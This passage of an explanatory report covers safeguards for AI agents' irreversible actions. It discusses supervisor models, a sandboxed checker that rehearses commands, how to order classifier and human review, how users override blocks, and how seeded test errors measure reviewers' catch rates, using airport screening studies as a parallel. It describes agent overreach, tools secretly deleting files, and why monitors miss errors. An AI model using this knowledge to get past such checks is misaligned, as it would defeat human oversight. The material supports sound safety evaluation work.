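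*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) found that newer models did intervene in the right runs. Five models supervised agents doing back-office work for an online shop, such as issuing refunds. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could replace only one action per run. Each supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and in between one and eight of the 25 that were heading for success.

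Detecting failing runs was easier than correcting them. The interventions raised the success rate of these runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, so most of them still failed. The false alarms did no measurable harm, because the agents usually finished the task anyway. Stopping a correct action could do much more harm in a hospital or a production system.

A check is more likely to catch problems the reviewer missed if it uses different evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records the effects. A language model then compares them with the user's request. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state. Running the command reveals harm that isn't visible in its text, such as when a project's settings cause `make clean` to delete the source code instead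 of temporary files.

The researchers tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. They also made a safe version of each task, using the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1% of those.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its own copy, so it blocks network access during the trial run. This means it can't safely rehearse deleting Birch's cloud database. To assess that deletion, a checker needs a preview computed from the cloud service's records, like the one for the firm's 38 databases.

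### Which check should come first

A team can arrange the two checks in several ways. Suppose again that agents request 20,000 actions a month, of which 20 are harmful. The table uses the overlap from Anthropic's experiment and the classifier's 0.4% false alarm rate. These two figures come from different tests, so the results are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Actions a person reviews | Harmful actions stopped |
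|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20,000 | 2.7 |
| Classifier alone | 0 | 17.8 |
| Classifier first, then a person reviews what it allowed | 19,902 | 17.9 |
| Person first, then the classifier reviews what they approved | 20,000 | 17.9 |
| Person decides only on what the classifier blocked | 98 | 2.6 to 17.8 |

Having a person review everything the classifier approves would waste almost all of their effort. They would read 19,902 prompts a month, of which about two are harmful, and if they caught harmful actions at the testers' rate, they would catch one every nine months. They might do even worse if they knew that the classifier had already approved everything. The medical students in the prescribing experiment missed more errors when the software failed to flag them than when there was no software.

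Having the person review first gives the same total in theory, and their judgement can't be influenced by a verdict they haven't seen. That is why an AI's code review would be shown only after the person has submitted their own. But the person still has to read every prompt, and they may relax because they know another check will follow.

The last arrangement requires far less reading, and harmful actions would no longer be rare among those the person reads, making up about 18 of the 98 blocked actions. But the person could also overrule a correct block. If they approved blocked actions as readily as the testers approved commands, they would let through 15 of the 18 harmful ones, and the team would do no better than a person alone. They would probably be more careful with an action that a program had just blocked, but the doctors who received kidney alerts overrode most of them, usually inappropriately.

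The number of false alarms also matters. In the first round of tests by Yang and colleagues, the lowest rate of blocking harmless actions was 10%. At that rate, the person would face about 2,000 false alarms a month and might soon start to dismiss them all. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in its automated code reviewer because people bypass tools that are too noisy.

Both companies reduce this burden by sending a block back to the agent first, so it can look for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users can also authorise a blocked action, but Anthropic says their message must name the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch that the agent would overwrite. This requirement resembles the hospital check in which prescribers typed the patient's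 initials, which prevented more errors than a single click did.

Different actions can use different arrangements. For most actions, the classifier alone is probably the best choice, since a person adds so little. For the few that are irreversible, a person should always decide, and should do so before seeing the classifier's verdict. If the classifier then objects, the person should have to name the exact target to go ahead. An engineer who has to type "Birch" to delete database 0417 has one more chance to remember that Birch is still a customer. Nobody has tested this combination, and it works only if there are few enough of these decisions for people to take each one seriously.

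## Measuring how much a review catches

Published catch rates come from other people's previews, errors and reviewers. To measure how well its own preview step works, a team therefore has to seed errors itself and count how many its reviewers stop.

### A procedure for testing a preview

Suppose the firm wants to test the preview that people see before an agent deletes customer databases. It could do so in seven steps:

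1. List the errors that the preview should stop. Past incidents and near misses are a good source. The firm might list deleting a database that a customer still uses, deleting more databases than the user requested, and deleting one that has no backup.
2. Make several realistic examples of each error. The easiest way is to take a real, correct request and change one detail, such as replacing Alder's database with Birch's.
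3. Check that the evidence appears in the preview. If it doesn't, the error counts against the preview's coverage, and there is no point in asking reviewers to find it.
4. Hide the examples in ordinary work. Reviewers should have their usual number of previews, their usual deadlines and their usual other duties. The examples should appear at random times, including late in the day.
5. Make sure nothing harmful can run. As in the experiment by Anthropic, the danger should exist only in the text on the screen, so approving a seeded preview only records the answer. The reviewer then sees the real preview and decides on that.
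6. Record every decision, including those on correct changes, with the time it took and the reviewer's confidence. Ask for a short reason when someone stops a change. A reviewer who rejects the deletion of Birch's database because the list is too long hasn't caught the error.
7. Report the results for each type of error.

The last step matters because an overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors. The table shows invented results for the firm, each with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that would fit the result).

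| Seeded error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer still uses the database | 18 of 60 | 30% | 20% to 43% |
| No backup | 36 of 60 | 60% | 47% to 71% |
| More databases than requested | 51 of 60 | 85% | 74% to 92% |
| All | 105 of 180 | 58% | 51% to 65% |

If the first type made up 80% of the firm's real errors and the other two made up 10% each, reviewers would catch about 39% of the errors, not 58%. Catch rates in Yan's study varied even more from one action to another.

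### Separating skill from willingness to block

A catch rate depends on how well reviewers can tell wrong changes from correct ones and how willing they are to block a change. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Researchers use it in airport baggage screening. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that each screening decision has one of four outcomes: stopping a dangerous bag (a hit), letting a dangerous bag through (a miss), stopping a harmless bag (a false alarm) or letting a harmless bag through (a correct rejection).

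The theory assumes that each change makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. The levels of suspicion follow one bell curve for correct changes and another for wrong changes. The two curves have the same width, but the average is higher for wrong changes. The reviewer blocks every change that raises their suspicion above some threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who can't tell wrong changes from correct ones has a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold. A positive criterion means the reviewer leans towards approval.

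If H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The 34 people in Yan's per-action group blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions. That gives

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) ≈ 0.24 + 1.56 ≈ 1.8

c ≈ −½ × (0.24 − 1.56) ≈ 0.66

The reviewers missed about 40% of the errors but blocked only 6% of the correct actions, so they leaned clearly towards approval. With a criterion of zero, the two rates would have been equal.

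Someone with the same sensitivity could get very different catch rates by moving the threshold:

| False alarm rate | Catch rate when d′ is 1.8 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 30% |
| 6% | 60% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 30% | 90% |

A team that reports only a catch rate can't tell whether a new preview helps people recognize errors or just makes them reject more actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study of four approval prompts, the fullest display raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, which suggests that the volunteers who saw that display were better at recognizing unsafe actions. The criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, which suggests that they were also more willing to block actions. The groups were small, however.

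The opposite shift can happen when errors become rare, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also describes. This would be a move towards the top row of the table, where the catch rate falls from 60% to 30% with no loss of sensitivity.

The figures for Yan's group are approximate because they combine everyone's decisions. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one blocks readily and the other rarely does. If their thresholds are two standard deviations apart, at 0.5 and 2.5, on either side of the midpoint, their combined rates give a d′ of about 1.3. Combining different kinds of error also affects the result. Without the phone call to the airport, the d′ for Yan's group rises to about 2.0. A team with enough data should calculate d′ for each reviewer and average the results.

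### How many seeded errors a test needs

If reviewers catch a share p of n seeded errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, and the formula gives a margin of plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. Most teams can't run a test that large, but they can use the formula to calculate how many errors they need for a given margin. They need the most when the catch rate is near 50%.

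The formula doesn't work when reviewers miss nothing, because the interval then has no width. Instead, you can calculate the chance of a perfect score at a given miss rate. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all of 59 seeded errors would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so a perfect score is reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

| What the team wants to show | Seeded errors needed |
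|---|---|
| Catch rate to within 10 points, if it is near 50% | About 97 |
| Catch rate to within 5 points, if it is near 50% | About 385 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 with no miss, or 93 with one |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 with no miss |
| A new preview raises the catch rate from 60% to 70% | About 350 with each preview |

With the number of errors in the last row, the team has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A test with 30 errors per preview would probably miss it.

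All these numbers assume that each decision is independent, but a person who approves one error is often more likely to approve the next. Yan's per-action group made 238 decisions about overreach, but they came from only 34 people, each of whom made seven. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is r, then n decisions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, the 238 decisions would be worth about 85. It is better to get a few decisions from many people than many decisions from a few.

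Seeding enough errors to measure the catch rate also conflicts with keeping them rare. Suppose 100 people each review ten previews a day, and the firm adds one seeded error for every 100 previews. At ten seeded errors a day, collecting 385 would take 39 working days. If only one real change in 1,000 is harmful, the test would make errors about 11 times as common as usual. Adding one seeded error per 1,000 previews would only double the usual rate, but the test would take more than a year and a half.

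### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted errors in live work for more than 20 years. Their method, called threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea of planting errors to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how threat image projection works. The system usually adds a false threat image to 1–4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false threat. If it didn't, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual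 Screener Performance*, add that a message also appears when a screener misses a planted threat.

Buser and colleagues analyzed almost 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They first asked how many planted threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

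r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

In the first six months, 93 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Doubling the number of planted threats would give about 0.82.

By the last six months, it took 189 planted threats for screeners' scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, because screeners were finding so many of the threats that their scores hardly differed. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the stored images.

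Screeners' scores on planted threats predicted how well they found real objects. The airport had also run covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items in the 1,184 tests analyzed. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the smuggled items. The scores are therefore useful for comparing people or tracking changes, but they overstate the share of real threats screeners would find.

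The system couldn't measure false alarms. It counted how often screeners rejected bags without planted threats, but many of the rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A team that counts rejected previews will have the same problem, because people also reject correct changes that they no longer want. Some airports insert an image of a whole bag instead, so they can also insert bags known to be harmless. The firm could similarly insert previews of deletions that it has already confirmed are correct.

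### Whether planted errors keep people alert

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also uses planted threats to keep its officers attentive, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The practice should help if people miss errors because they rarely see any.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested the effect of planted letters in four experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In all four, planting letters increased the share of the other rare letters that students found. In one experiment, that share rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no clear change in false alarms.

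However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people had to look for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of them, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted letters drew people's attention to similar shapes. People still improved without being told whether they had found a planted letter, but only at finding the letter planted most often.

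The paper also describes earlier research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners at the airports that adopted it found the work more engaging. But *CCTV*, a study in which 73 people watched a 90-minute video from an industrial plant, found no statistically significant benefit from inserting artificial objects.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to previews. Planted letters made up between a sixth and a quarter of what the students saw in the sessions that included them, far more than a team could add to ordinary work. Reviewing a proposed deletion is also very different from searching for a letter. If the results carry over, planting only wrong-customer errors might help people notice other wrong customers but not missing backups. The main reason to plant errors is to measure how much reviewers catch, though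 it may also make them more alert.

### Consent, trust and cost

Participants in an experiment can leave, but employees can't easily refuse a test that is part of their job. A reasonable compromise is for the firm to tell everyone in advance that some previews will be tests, what it will record and who will see the records, but not when the tests will appear. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the airport was monitoring them in this way. Yan's participants agreed to take part in a study of working with an AI assistant.

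The firm should use the results to judge the preview, not the reviewer. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, but those airports can collect hundreds of results per screener in six months. With one seeded error per 100 previews, each of the firm's reviewers would see one every ten working days, so collecting 100 results per reviewer would take about four years. In the meantime, penalties could teach reviewers to reject anything unusual.

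Planted errors can also make people less careful with real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. Similarly, an engineer could approve an alarming deletion because they assume it is a test. The firm should therefore require reviewers to stop any suspicious change, even if they think it is a test, and should keep rejected changes blocked until someone has investigated them.

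Ten seeded errors a day, at two minutes and 40 seconds each, would take the whole team only 27 minutes. Making realistic examples and replacing old ones would probably take longer.

### How a test can mislead

A planted error may be easy to spot because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the planted threat lay at an odd angle to its surroundings, such as a bomb that didn't line up with the laptop and belt in the same tray. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, but a command written in an unusual style could be a much bigger clue. A planted error can also be too obviously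 dangerous. A preview of a command to delete every database is a poor test of whether people would notice that one of 38 databases belongs to Birch.

Reviewers may also find out about the test. GAO describes covert tests in which local TSA staff arranged for people to carry prohibited items through security. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, officers generally did worse. The likely reason is that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, since smaller airports struggled to find people the officers wouldn't recognize. Colleagues who sit together can also warn one another about a seeded database, so each example should be used only briefly. The TSA uses its results to replace planted images that officers nearly always find and to check whether those they often miss are unrealistically difficult.

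Participants with nothing at stake, like Anthropic's testers, may be less careful than usual, or more careful because someone is watching. The error could go in either direction, so no standard correction can fix it. The best remedy is to test people on their own work.

Making errors too common in a test can raise the catch rate, but it also hides what share of objections would be false alarms in real use. In Yan's per-action group, 142 of the 164 blocked actions were overreach, so 87% of blocks were right. If only one action in 1,000 were wrong and people blocked at the same rates, 1% of blocks would be right. Nearly all objections would then be to correct actions, and reviewers would probably soon object less.

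High approval rates and reviewer confidence can make a poor preview look successful. Approvals may rise because people have stopped reading, and reviewers can be confident in code that contains a silent defect. But confidence is worth recording, because errors that people approve with high confidence show where the preview gives false reassurance.
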